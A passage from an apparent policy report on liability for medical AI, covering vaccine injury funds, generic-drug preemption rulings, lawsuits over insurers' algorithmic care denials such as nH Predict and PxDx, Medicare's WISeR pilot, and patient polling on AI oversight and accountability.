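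Kennedy has much more freedom over the pandemic fund. According to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*, HHS planned to propose a table of COVID-19 vaccine injuries in November 2026, but it does not appear to have published the table by early December. A table could help people with recognized injuries, such as heart inflammation in young men. Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table* reports a lawyer's concern that Kennedy could add scientifically unsound injuries and then argue that courts cannot review the decision.

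The government has not removed the liability shields, and in May 2026 Kennedy signed a new one. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to shield drugmakers pursuing hantavirus treatments* reports that the new shield protects makers and users of treatments for a hantavirus, including a drug the FDA has not approved. In June, HHS set dates for ending the emergency authorizations of COVID-19 products, with the last ending in June 2027. Those authorizations are separate from the immunity described in the American Hospital Association's *Certain PREP Act liability protections for COVID-19 countermeasures extended through 2029*.

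Representatives Lloyd Doggett, a Democrat, and Lloyd Smucker, a Republican, introduced a bill in July to repair the main fund. According to *New Bipartisan Legislation to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation* (Office of Congressman Lloyd Doggett, 2026), the bill would open the fund to COVID-19 claims, raise the limits on awards and the tax, require at least ten special masters, and give people five years to file. Similar bills have failed before.

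In October HHS announced a broader plan to study vaccine injuries, including a new clinic at the National Institutes of Health, an updated monitoring system, and reimbursements for doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Better monitoring could partly replace the information that lawsuits used to uncover. But paying doctors for reports will probably increase the number of reports whether or not injuries increase, and critics of vaccines may present the rise as proof of harm.

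### The same pill with and without a right to sue

Generic drugs are a clearer example of limited liability than vaccines because injured patients who cannot sue have no compensation fund to turn to. This limit came from three Supreme Court decisions about how state injury law fits with federal rules on drug labels, not from a vote in Congress.

| Case | Drug and injury | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
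| *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) | Brand-name Phenergan; amputated forearm | Inadequate warning | The patient can sue |
| *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) | Generic metoclopramide; lasting movement disorder | Inadequate warning | Federal law bars the claim |
| *Mutual v. Bartlett* (2013) | Generic sulindac; severe skin reaction and near-blindness | Defective design | Federal law bars the claim |

Diana Levine, a musician, developed gangrene in her arm after a clinic used a risky method to inject her with Phenergan, Wyeth's nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but federal rules let brand-name makers strengthen a warning before the agency approves the change. Wyeth could therefore have obeyed both federal law and the stronger duty under Vermont law, and the Supreme Court let Levine keep her multimillion-dollar award.

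A generic maker cannot strengthen a warning on its own because its label must match the brand's. In *Mensing*, the Court held by five votes to four that a generic maker could not obey a state duty to give a stronger warning without breaking federal law, so federal law overrode the state duty. Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote the opinion, conceded that the difference from *Levine* "makes little sense" from the patients' point of view.

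Karen Bartlett tried to avoid this problem by challenging the drug's design, and a jury awarded her $21 million. But a generic maker cannot change the active ingredient either, and the Court rejected the argument that the maker could have obeyed both state and federal law by taking the drug off the market.

Despite these rulings, a patient can sue if the generic maker failed to copy a stronger warning that the brand-name drug already carried. California lets patients who took a generic sue the brand-name maker that wrote the label, and Massachusetts allows it when that company was reckless, but most states do not. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic makers update their own warnings, which would probably have made many lawsuits possible again. It withdrew the proposal in 2018.

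Generics fill about 90 percent of American prescriptions, up from about 75 percent when the Court decided *Mensing*. This increase is weak evidence that patients accept limited liability, because pharmacists routinely substitute generics, insurers charge more for the brand, and the bottle carries no notice about the right to sue. The two women in *Mensing* had prescriptions for the brand-name drug but received the generic at the pharmacy.

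An informed patient might still choose the generic. Suppose the brand costs her $480 more a year, and one user in 20,000 suffers an injury each year for which a suit over the warning would bring $1 million. The right to sue is then worth an average of $50 a year to her, so giving it up for the lower price is a good deal. But a patient who is injured loses a $1 million claim, which is a reason to pair the cheaper product with a compensation fund. Generics may therefore sell well because patients don't know they are giving up the right to sue or because they have made a sensible choice, so high sales are little evidence of whether people think the rule is fair.

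### Purdue Pharma and bankruptcy

Bankruptcy can also limit what a drug maker and its owners pay. Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 while facing thousands of lawsuits. Members of the Sackler family, who owned it, had taken about $11 billion out of the company over the previous decade. They offered up to $6 billion toward a settlement if the court would also block future opioid suits against them, although they had not filed for bankruptcy themselves. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a bankruptcy court cannot block such suits without the consent of the people who could bring them. The family and company then negotiated a new deal worth about $7.4 billion, which a judge approved in November 2025. People who do not agree to give up their claims can still sue the Sacklers. The ruling makes it harder for rich owners to use a company's bankruptcy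 to protect themselves. It offers much less to a patient hurt by a small AI developer that goes bankrupt, because the developer's investors are usually not liable for her injury.

### A vaccine-style fund for medical AI

Several scholars have suggested a similar fund for patients harmed by medical AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* (Maliha, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) includes no-fault compensation among several options and cites the vaccine program as a precedent. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) argues that AI strengthens the older case for such schemes because it makes fault hard to establish. Sie's no-fault proposal has the same aim.

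Even Ruby Lowe's claim against Cerner over a misleading start time was expensive to pursue, and a patient whose bleed was missed by a neural network may never find out why. With a fund, she would have to show only that the tool missed the bleed and that the delay injured her. A fund could also pay when nobody was careless, and it would produce a public count of injuries involving medical AI, which the courts have not produced.

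The reasons for shielding vaccine makers mostly don't apply to AI developers. Lawsuits are not driving them out of the market, and the number of authorized AI devices keeps growing. A scan-reading tool mainly benefits the patient whose scan it reads and does not protect her neighbors the way a vaccine does. Lawmakers who want to compensate patients can create a fund without limiting the right to sue.

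Causation would also be harder to establish. Vaccines are given to healthy people, and the table lists which injuries may follow and how soon. The woman with the head injury was already bleeding when the tool read her scan, so the fund would have to decide how she would have done with a correct reading. Much the same dispute makes malpractice cases expensive.

A similar fund for medical AI might also cost far more per use than the vaccine fund. Vaccine awards have averaged about $380,000 since the program began. At two awards per million doses, the fund needs roughly $0.76 a dose, almost exactly the current tax. The British audit of a brain-bleed detector found 16 missed bleeds in about 1,320 scans, or roughly 12,000 per million. Even if radiologists caught nearly all of these and only one missed bleed in 100 led to an award of the same size, the AI fund would need about $46 a scan, and most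 of the patients it paid would have lost far more than $380,000. A levy that high could discourage hospitals from using tools that prevent more injuries than they cause.

A flat levy would also weaken deterrence, as the vaccine fund does, and this would matter more for AI devices because few have gone through the kind of trials that vaccines have. A fund could instead charge each developer according to its record of injuries and recover its payments from any developer that hid a known flaw. That would keep most of the incentive to be careful, but it would also give developers a reason to fight claims, making the fund slower and more like a court.

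A limited pilot fund would make more sense than a fund for all medical AI. An autonomous eye exam for diabetics fails mainly by missing disease that an eye specialist can later confirm from the stored photographs, so a table could define that injury fairly easily. The pilot should let patients reject an award and sue, as the main vaccine fund does, and it should pay their lawyers. The pandemic fund does neither, and most of its claimants have received nothing.

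## Health insurers that use algorithms to deny care

Many American health insurers use software to help judge whether care is necessary, and federal law often spares them from paying for the injuries that follow a wrongful denial. Their record is probably the closest available guide to how firms behave when they automate decisions and face limited liability.

### Where algorithms enter utilization review

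In utilization review, an insurer checks whether care is medically necessary before paying for it. The insurer can do this before treatment (called prior authorization), during a hospital or nursing home stay, or after treatment, when the bill arrives.

nH Predict, software from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving the hospital, and for how long, by comparing her diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of earlier patients. An accurate estimate can still be a bad rule for ending coverage. If half of similar patients recover within 17 days, an insurer that stops paying on day 17 cuts off the other half too early.

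Cigna's PxDx system checks whether the diagnosis code on a claim is on a list of diagnoses for which Cigna covers the test or treatment billed. If it isn't, the claim becomes a candidate for denial. The test or treatment may have been unnecessary, but the doctor's office may also have entered the wrong code, or the patient may have needed the care for an unusual reason.

Insurers also use software that approves routine requests at once and sends the rest to a nurse or doctor. This is fairly safe if the software cannot deny requests. But a reviewer who sees only the requests the software did not approve may start out expecting to deny them.

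### What a wrongly denied member can recover

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which Congress wrote mainly to protect pensions, also governs health plans from private employers. A member can sue under it for benefits the plan owes her or for certain court orders, such as an injunction. The act provides no damages for pain, lost earnings or death, and it displaces most state laws that would allow them.

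The Supreme Court applied this limit to treatment decisions in *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004). Aetna had refused to pay for the arthritis drug that Juan Davila's doctor prescribed. He took another drug instead and alleged that a severe reaction to it put him in the hospital. The Court also decided the case of Ruby Calad, who went home after a hysterectomy because a Cigna nurse would not approve a longer stay. She returned to the emergency room with complications. Both sued under a Texas law that required insurers to use ordinary care in treatment decisions. The Court unanimously held that ERISA barred their suits. It pointed out that they could have paid for the care themselves and claimed the money back, or asked a judge to order coverage.

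Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a $10,000 treatment, and the member suffers a $500,000 injury because she goes without it. Her remedy depends on where she got her insurance.

| Source of coverage | What she can usually get from the insurer |
|---|---|
| Private employer | The $10,000 benefit, and perhaps her legal fees |
| Medicare Advantage | The $10,000 benefit, through Medicare's appeals process |
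| Bought directly, or from a state or local government employer | The $10,000 benefit and, in many states, damages for the $500,000 injury |

Few people who need a $10,000 treatment can pay for it first and sue later. A patient who never had the treatment may have no bill for the insurer to reimburse.

If the refusal has a 1 in 20 chance of causing the injury, the average harm is $25,000. An insurer that bore the full loss would pay for the treatment to save money. Under ERISA, an insurer mostly risks having to pay the $10,000 it already owed. If one in ten wrongly denied members gets the decision reversed, each wrongful denial saves an average of $9,000. The insurer may lose some of that saving to later medical bills, since an injured member often stays on the plan and needs more care, but the member bears the pain and lost earnings herself.

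Roughly two-thirds of workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, in which the employer pays the claims and the insurer only administers them. A wrongful denial in these plans saves money for the employer rather than the insurer, though the insurer may win business by keeping the employer's costs down.

The patient's doctor does not have the insurer's protection. In *Wickline v. State* (1986), a California appeals court wrote that a doctor who accepts a payer's refusal without protest cannot avoid responsibility for the patient's care. A doctor who discharges a patient too early because the patient's coverage has ended may therefore face a malpractice suit.

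Medicare Advantage plans, which are private, now cover more than half of the people on Medicare. Federal standards for these plans preempt, or displace, state laws and regulations, except those on licensing and insurers' solvency. Members must also normally complete a long series of appeals before going to court. *Class Action Accuses UnitedHealthcare of Misleading Seniors Into Giving Up Medicare Benefits* (2025), a press release in National Law Review, quotes a federal judge in California who dismissed a suit against UnitedHealth solely because of preemption but said she did not "minimize the seriousness of the allegations".

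### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Wendell Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026). Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the health insurance industry's practices.

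Lokken's estate and other Medicare Advantage members sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and threatened to fire employees who departed from it. Potter describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the days the tool projected. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. In a 2023 statement reprinted by Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), a spokesman called it a guide that helps the company tell providers and families what care a patient may need.

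In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth. The bad-faith claim, for example, would have required him to judge whether the company's coverage decisions were reasonable, which Medicare's rules already govern. He kept the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith because UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions. A court can check whether the company kept that promise without deciding what care Medicare should cover.

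None of the plaintiffs had finished the appeals process, but Tunheim excused them from that requirement. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got far enough to reach a court. If that is true, almost nobody could finish the process. At this stage he had to assume the allegations were true, so his ruling does not establish that UnitedHealth did any of this.

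The surviving claims depend on one sentence in the plan documents, so an insurer could probably avoid similar suits by rewriting it to mention software, much as AI developers protect themselves with disclaimers.

They may also bring members little money. According to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), one measure of damages is the extra premium members paid for a review by doctors they did not get. Alternatively, the members ask for compensation for the broken promises. Most Medicare Advantage members pay no premium beyond the standard Medicare one, so their overpayment will be hard to calculate. A magistrate judge also let UnitedHealth add the defense that courts should not second-guess prices filed with a regulator, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) from September 1.

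The suit has been more useful as a source of information. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment, how much money the company expected to save and how it evaluated the staff who used it. UnitedHealth can withhold the source code and underlying data. The magistrate judge left open whether the tool decides coverage. If these documents become public, regulators and employers could eventually learn more from them than they have from any court so far.

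### Humana and Cigna

Humana also used nH Predict, and its members have brought a similar suit. One of them, Sharon Merkley, alleges that Humana denied the same care seven times within 30 days, each time after she had won an appeal. In the *Memorandum Opinion & Order*, the judge for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky let the members proceed with claims for breach of contract, bad faith in carrying out the contract, and fraud. The fraud claim is that Humana sold its plans without disclosing that an algorithm would make coverage decisions. The opinion contradicts itself on the unjust enrichment claim, calling it "not preempted" in one place and "preempted" in another.

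The Cigna suit concerns employer plans, so it shows how ERISA limits lawsuits over automated denials. The plaintiffs rely on a ProPublica report that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna called the report "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

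Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on the case in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna argued that it had kept its promise of review by a medical director because its doctors approve or deny the claims. Drozd held that the plan's wording does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Like Tunheim, he assumed that the plaintiffs' account of the facts was true.

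The judge did look at evidence on one question, whether PxDx had been used on the plaintiffs' insurance claims, and it favored Cigna. A company doctor swore that the system had not been used on the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, because Cigna had no record of the letters it sends after a PxDx denial. The plaintiffs offered nothing to contradict her, so those three lost their legal claims about the system. Patients can easily mistake an ordinary denial for an automated one because the two look much the same to them.

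All six also lost their claims for the denied benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to use of automated algorithm in benefit decisions allowed to proceed*.

| Defendant | Claims that remain | What the plaintiffs could win |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | Breach of contract and of the duty of good faith | Overpaid premiums or compensation for the breach |
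| Humana | The same two, and fraud | Mainly premiums paid for a review they did not get |
| Cigna | Breach of duty under ERISA and unfair competition under California law, for three plaintiffs | Mainly an order to change how Cigna reviews claims |

None of the three cases is close to trial. Each must first go through class certification, in which a judge decides whether the named plaintiffs can sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until October 15 to request certification and Humana until January 13, 2027, to respond. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Scheduling Order* (2026) set the same October deadline in the Cigna case and gave Cigna until December 23 to oppose the request. In the UnitedHealth case, the U.S. District Court for the District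 of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a December 31 deadline for the request and a trial-ready date of about December 2027, but in September the magistrate judge told the parties to propose new dates.

### The 90 percent error rate

The members' complaint alleges that more than 90 percent of the denials patients appealed were reversed. News stories and social media posts often report this figure as nH Predict's error rate, but no court has found that the tool is wrong that often.

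The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and, at a 90 percent reversal rate, 180 reversals. Those results are almost no evidence of how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. The true error rate could be far below 90 percent if people appeal mainly when a denial is plainly wrong, but it could still be high if frail patients give up on good claims.

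A reversal does not always prove a mistake either. The patient's doctor may have sent records that the insurer lacked the first time, or the patient's condition may have changed. The plaintiffs also weaken the figure themselves by alleging that UnitedHealth pays claims late in the appeals process to keep them out of court. If they are right, some reversals are a legal tactic and weak evidence of whether the patient needed the care.

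A better method is to have independent doctors check a random sample of denials. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services did this with 250 prior authorization denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. The reviewers found that 13 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The study predates most current software and did not assess nH Predict separately. If the same share applied to all Medicare Advantage denials in 2023, insurers wrongly refused about 416,000 requests that year, which would be a serious problem even though 13 percent is far below 90 percent.

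### How often insurers deny care and members appeal

Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions in 2023 and denied 3.2 million requests, or 6.4 percent. Members appealed about 12 percent of the denials, and more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded, according to figures Potter collects. In federal data for 2024, KFF counted about 53 million decisions and 4.1 million denials, or 7.7 percent, with similar rates of appeal and success.

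At those rates, appeals reverse roughly one denial in ten. Most of the rest stand because nobody challenges them. Members may not know they can appeal, may be too ill to do it, or may accept that the insurer was right.

People who buy insurance on the federal marketplace appeal even less often. KFF found that insurers there denied nearly one in five in-network claims in 2023 and that members appealed fewer than 1 percent of those denials. Many of the denials had administrative causes, such as missing paperwork, so the denial rate is not comparable with Medicare Advantage's. Private employers' plans cover far more people but publish no equivalent figures.

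The most detailed evidence on automation comes from the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which obtained internal documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. Its majority staff reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that patients need after a hospital stay, rose from 10.9 percent of prior authorization requests in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. In 2022 Humana denied requests for post-acute care at more than 16 times its overall denial rate.

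The magistrate judge in the UnitedHealth case cited the Senate report as confirmation that the company's denial rate more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But the timing alone does not show that the software caused the increase. UnitedHealth also changed who reviewed the requests, and insurers had relaxed their reviews early in the pandemic, which may have made the 2020 rate unusually low. The company gave the court evidence that it does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals, both of which count toward the overall rate.

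Skilled nursing facilities, where UnitedHealth does use the tool, are therefore a better test. The subcommittee found that the company's denial rate for them was about nine times higher in 2022 than in 2019. That makes a connection with the software more likely. To confirm it, researchers would need to compare similar patients whose reviewers did and did not see a prediction, and only UnitedHealth has the data to do that.

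### Medicare's own pilot

Traditional Medicare, the program run directly by the government, has seldom required prior authorization. In January 2026 it began testing AI-assisted review in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington through a planned six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. The pilot covers a short list of services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery.

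Technology companies review the prior authorization requests with AI, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as she likes. She can also treat the patient without prior authorization, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

Medicare pays each company a share of the money its reviews save, adjusted for measures such as speed and accuracy. Like insurers, the companies therefore have a financial reason to refuse care, and they do not pay if a mistaken refusal injures a patient. The case for the pilot is that some of these services are wasteful and that unnecessary surgery also injures people. Medicare's annual spending on skin substitutes, for example, rose from a few hundred million dollars to more than $10 billion within about five years.

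Medicare could learn much more from WISeR than the lawsuits have revealed about insurers. It has claims from patients both in the six WISeR states and elsewhere, so it can check whether patients whose doctors faced review later had more emergency visits, pain treatment or deaths. Spending alone would not show this, since it could fall because the program cut waste or because it cut care that people needed. Medicare should also have outside doctors check a random sample of refusals, as the inspector general did, and publish the results for each company.

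### Laws that require a clinician to make the denial

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025 and allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. An insurer may use AI in the review, but the tool must consider the patient's history and circumstances and cannot rely only on data about groups. State regulators can inspect the tool. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have since passed laws with similar aims.

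California already had the central part of this rule. The statute the Cigna plaintiffs rely on had long allowed only qualified clinicians to deny care as unnecessary. It was in force during the two months in 2022 when, the plaintiffs allege, doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna argues that it complied because doctors made the decisions. A law that requires a clinician's approval can therefore still let software make the decisions in practice, unless it also specifies what the clinician must do.

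Having doctors properly review each request would cost more. If they had spent five minutes on each of those 300,000 requests, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 74 doctors working full-time for two months. At $150 an hour, that is $12.50 per request, which is small compared with a $10,000 treatment but significant for a cheap test. Insurers therefore have good reason to automate reviews of cheap tests, but little excuse for automating reviews of weeks of nursing care.

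Under Utah's draft law on clinical AI, a review would not count if the reviewer was too rushed or poorly informed to judge each output. Legislators could apply the same test to insurers. Regulators could then ask how long each reviewer spent, which records she opened and how often she disagreed with the software.

No published study appears to have measured whether SB 1120 or the similar laws reduced wrongful denials, but the experience of Medicare Advantage is discouraging. Since January 2024, federal rules have required these plans to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, and a physician or other suitable professional must review any denial on medical grounds. The denial rate still rose from 6.4 to 7.7 percent in 2024, though insurers may have received weaker requests, and the rate might have risen further without the rules.

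State laws also do not cover many patients. They generally do not apply to self-funded employer plans, because ERISA exempts those plans from state insurance regulation, and federal standards override most of these laws for Medicare Advantage plans. SB 1120 may not protect a Californian whose employer pays employees' claims itself, even if her insurance card names a company the state regulates.

### Why members stay

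When Medicare members chose their plans for 2025, the UnitedHealth lawsuit was a year old and the Senate report had just come out. UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage membership still grew by several hundred thousand that year. Membership fell in 2026, but to restore its profits the company had cut benefits and left some counties, so the fall is weak evidence that members lost trust.

Members often can't see the harm from wrongful denials, trace it to their insurer or switch to another one. Medicare Advantage insurers issue roughly one prior authorization denial a year for every ten members, so most members haven't had one recently. Those who have may not know whether software was involved, because the letter may give no reason except that the care was not medically necessary, which sounds like a doctor's judgment.

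Workers usually cannot change insurers easily. The employer picks the plan, many employers offer only one insurer, and leaving the plan may mean paying the full price of other coverage or finding another job. Employers can more easily punish an insurer because they buy for thousands of people and can demand data on denials and appeals. But an employer with a self-funded plan saves money when the insurer denies a claim, and may hear about wrongful denials only from the few workers who complain to the employer.

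Medicare members can choose their own plans, though mostly during a few months each year. KFF found that nearly seven in ten do not compare plans during the main enrollment period. Returning to traditional Medicare can be expensive, because in all but four states private insurers can usually refuse to sell supplemental coverage to people with health problems after their first year in Medicare Advantage. A woman who learns in a nursing home that her plan denies too much care may no longer be able to get that coverage when switching would help her most.

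An insurer may also lose little when a member who was denied care leaves. A hospital loses future income when a dissatisfied patient goes elsewhere, but a member who needs months of rehabilitation may cost an insurer more than it receives for covering her. Medicare pays plans more for sicker members, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. An insurer's profits could therefore rise when the members with the most reason to complain leave. The insurer is punished only if it loses healthy members who have heard about the denials.

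Medicare Advantage members now have somewhat more information about their plans, which since 2026 have had to publish their rates of prior authorization approvals, denials and successful appeals each year. The figures combine all services, so a plan that approves nearly every scan can have a low overall denial rate while refusing a quarter of requests for nursing care. A high denial rate may also result from careless requests by local doctors. Medicare could make the figures much more useful by reporting post-acute care separately and adding the results of independent checks. It could then show them to a random half of the people who compare plans on its website and see whether they choose different plans from the other half.

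## What patients say and choose when accountability is at stake

Americans say in polls that they want a clinician to check medical AI, and most worry that it is unclear who is responsible for its mistakes. But no published study appears to have tested whether the liability rule changes their trust or their willingness to use a service. The closest polls and experiments mostly vary who checks the AI rather than who is liable for its mistakes.

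### Comfort depends on the question

*Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a Gallup poll from November 2026 in which over half of American adults said they would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them. *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) reports that only 36 percent of primary care clinicians thought their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, about 20 points below the share of patients who said they were.

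Respondents to other 2026 polls were not promised an override, and most of these polls found less comfort with AI. Pew's October result comes from a panel of randomly selected adults, described in Pasquini's *Methodology* (2026), and *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports the main figure. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) commissioned a January poll of 1,007 adults. Handler, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Your doctor may already be using AI*, asked about doctors' use of AI, and Wolters Kluwer's *AI in clinical settings is creating both alignment and tension* covers patients' comfort with particular tasks.

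| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI decisions that a clinician can override | Over half comfortable |
| Wolters Kluwer | AI making a diagnosis and recommending treatment | 48% comfortable |
| Ohio State | AI as part of their care | 42% open to it |
| Pew | Their provider relying on AI for diagnosis and treatment | 60% uncomfortable |
| Handler and colleagues | Their doctor using AI | About 25% comfortable |

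Pew had also found 60 percent uncomfortable in early 2023, according to EMJ GOLD's *New survey takes patient pulse on AI in healthcare*. The share open to AI in Ohio State's poll fell from 52 percent in 2024 to 42 percent in 2026. AI became far more capable over those years, so better technology alone has not made people more comfortable.

None of these questions mentions who would pay for a mistake. People who want a doctor to be able to override the AI may trust the doctor's judgment more, or they may want a person who can be held responsible.

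In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 75 percent of patients were concerned about unclear accountability if AI contributed to a poor outcome, 74 percent about privacy and security, and 72 percent about bias. These figures are so close that respondents may simply have agreed with every worry on the list. To learn how much accountability matters to people, researchers have to make them choose between it and something else they want.

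### Trust in the hospital behind the tool

*Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) reports a survey of 2,039 American adults in June and July 2023. About 66 percent had low trust in their health care system to use AI responsibly, and 58 percent had low trust in it to make sure an AI tool would not harm them. The second question is closer to liability, but it is about preventing harm rather than paying for it.

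People who trusted the health care system in general had about four times the odds of trusting its use of AI. For example, if a quarter of the low-trust group trusted their system with AI, about 59 percent of the high-trust group would. People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care were less trusting. Knowing that AI can recommend treatments to doctors made no clear difference to trust.

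People's answers about AI therefore seem to depend heavily on what they already think of their hospital. If a hospital treats an injured patient badly, people might trust its AI less, even if no software was involved. But respondents took the survey only once, so it cannot show that one kind of trust causes the other.

In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a survey in Singapore, 83 percent of respondents had some or a lot of trust in the health care system, and 95 percent had some or a lot of trust in physicians. Even so, 51 percent had some or a lot of fear that AI would unintentionally harm people. These results may not apply outside Singapore.

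Concern about liability may also depend on how ill someone is. In the 2021 experiment *Patients’ Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care*, patients with acute conditions were more likely to worry about it. These patients often have the least time to compare hospitals.

### Making people choose

Unlike polls, choice experiments make people trade one feature for another. Participants see pairs of hypothetical services that differ in several ways and pick one from each pair. Researchers then estimate how much each feature influenced the choices.

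*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug et al., 2021) measured how much weight 1,027 Danes gave to different factors in the use of AI in health care. Whether a physician had final responsibility for treatment decisions carried 46.8 percent of the total weight, an explanation of the AI's decision 27.3 percent, and testing for discrimination 14.8 percent. All other factors, including accuracy, made up the remaining 11 percent or so.

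In a newer American experiment, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, participants chose between AI-assisted visits for a rash, and the AI's accuracy affected their choices most. The visits varied in six features, and the choices produced 36,000 observations, according to MacKenzie (2026) in *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI*. A clinician's presence made people 18.4 percent more likely to choose a visit. FDA approval and certification by national or local bodies also increased that likelihood.

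The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a feature's measured importance depends on how much it varies among the options. Accuracy will look unimportant if every service is between 90 and 92 percent accurate, and will probably matter most if the range is 60 to 99 percent. Danes may also see a doctor's responsibility differently from Americans, and a rash is less frightening than many illnesses.

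A larger problem is that a physician with "final responsibility" also checks the AI and can reject its advice, so people may value that check without caring whom they could sue. Ploug and colleagues' result is good evidence that people want a doctor in charge, but it does little to show that they want any particular liability rule.

Another experiment suggests that trust and willingness to use a product can differ. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, participants received different information about an AI device. Three kinds raised their intention to use it:

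| Information | Odds of intending to use the device | If 50% would use it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A health professional oversees it | 1.47 times as high | 60% |
| Its performance is high rather than low | 1.59 times as high | 61% |
| A regulator has approved it | 1.73 times as high | 63% |

The margins of error for high performance, regulatory approval and professional oversight overlap too much to rank the three. Only high performance clearly made people more likely to say they would trust the device's results. Approval and oversight may have reassured participants that someone else would catch mistakes.

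In the United States, the premarket approval that reassures patients may also limit their right to sue over the tool. The American experiment did not include the right to sue among its six features, so it cannot show whether people would still prefer approval if they knew about this limit.

### How patients rate doctors who use AI

Doctors may have a reason not to tell patients that they use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 American adults saw advertisements for family doctors, some of which said the doctor used AI for paperwork, diagnosis or treatment. People rated those doctors as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, and were less willing to make an appointment with them, even when the doctors used AI only for paperwork.

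Disagreement with the AI can also hurt a doctor's image. *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty* (Shannon, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants had a stress-management session with a doctor simulated by a language model. They saw the doctor as lazier and less certain when an AI disagreed. Mock jurors also tended to penalize doctors who rejected correct AI advice, but Shannon's participants were judging a simulated consultation, not an injury.

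Patients want to know when AI is used in their care. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 72 percent of adults surveyed in June 2026 said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them. Yet *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that nearly half did not know whether AI had played a part in their own care. *53% of US adults feel they have no say* (Gleeson, 2026) reports that 53 percent felt they had little or no control over its use. Patients who don't know that a provider uses AI cannot leave because of it, even if they distrust it.

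### Whom people would hold responsible

Khullar and colleagues compared the public's views with those of physicians in *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Respondents could hold more than one party liable for an error in AI-assisted care.

| Party that should be liable | Public | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 66.0% | 57.3% |
| AI vendor | 32.9% | 43.8% |
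| Health care organization | 22.6% | 29.2% |

Each group tended to hold others responsible, but most physicians still accepted liability. People in the more recent Romanian survey also most often held the clinician responsible.

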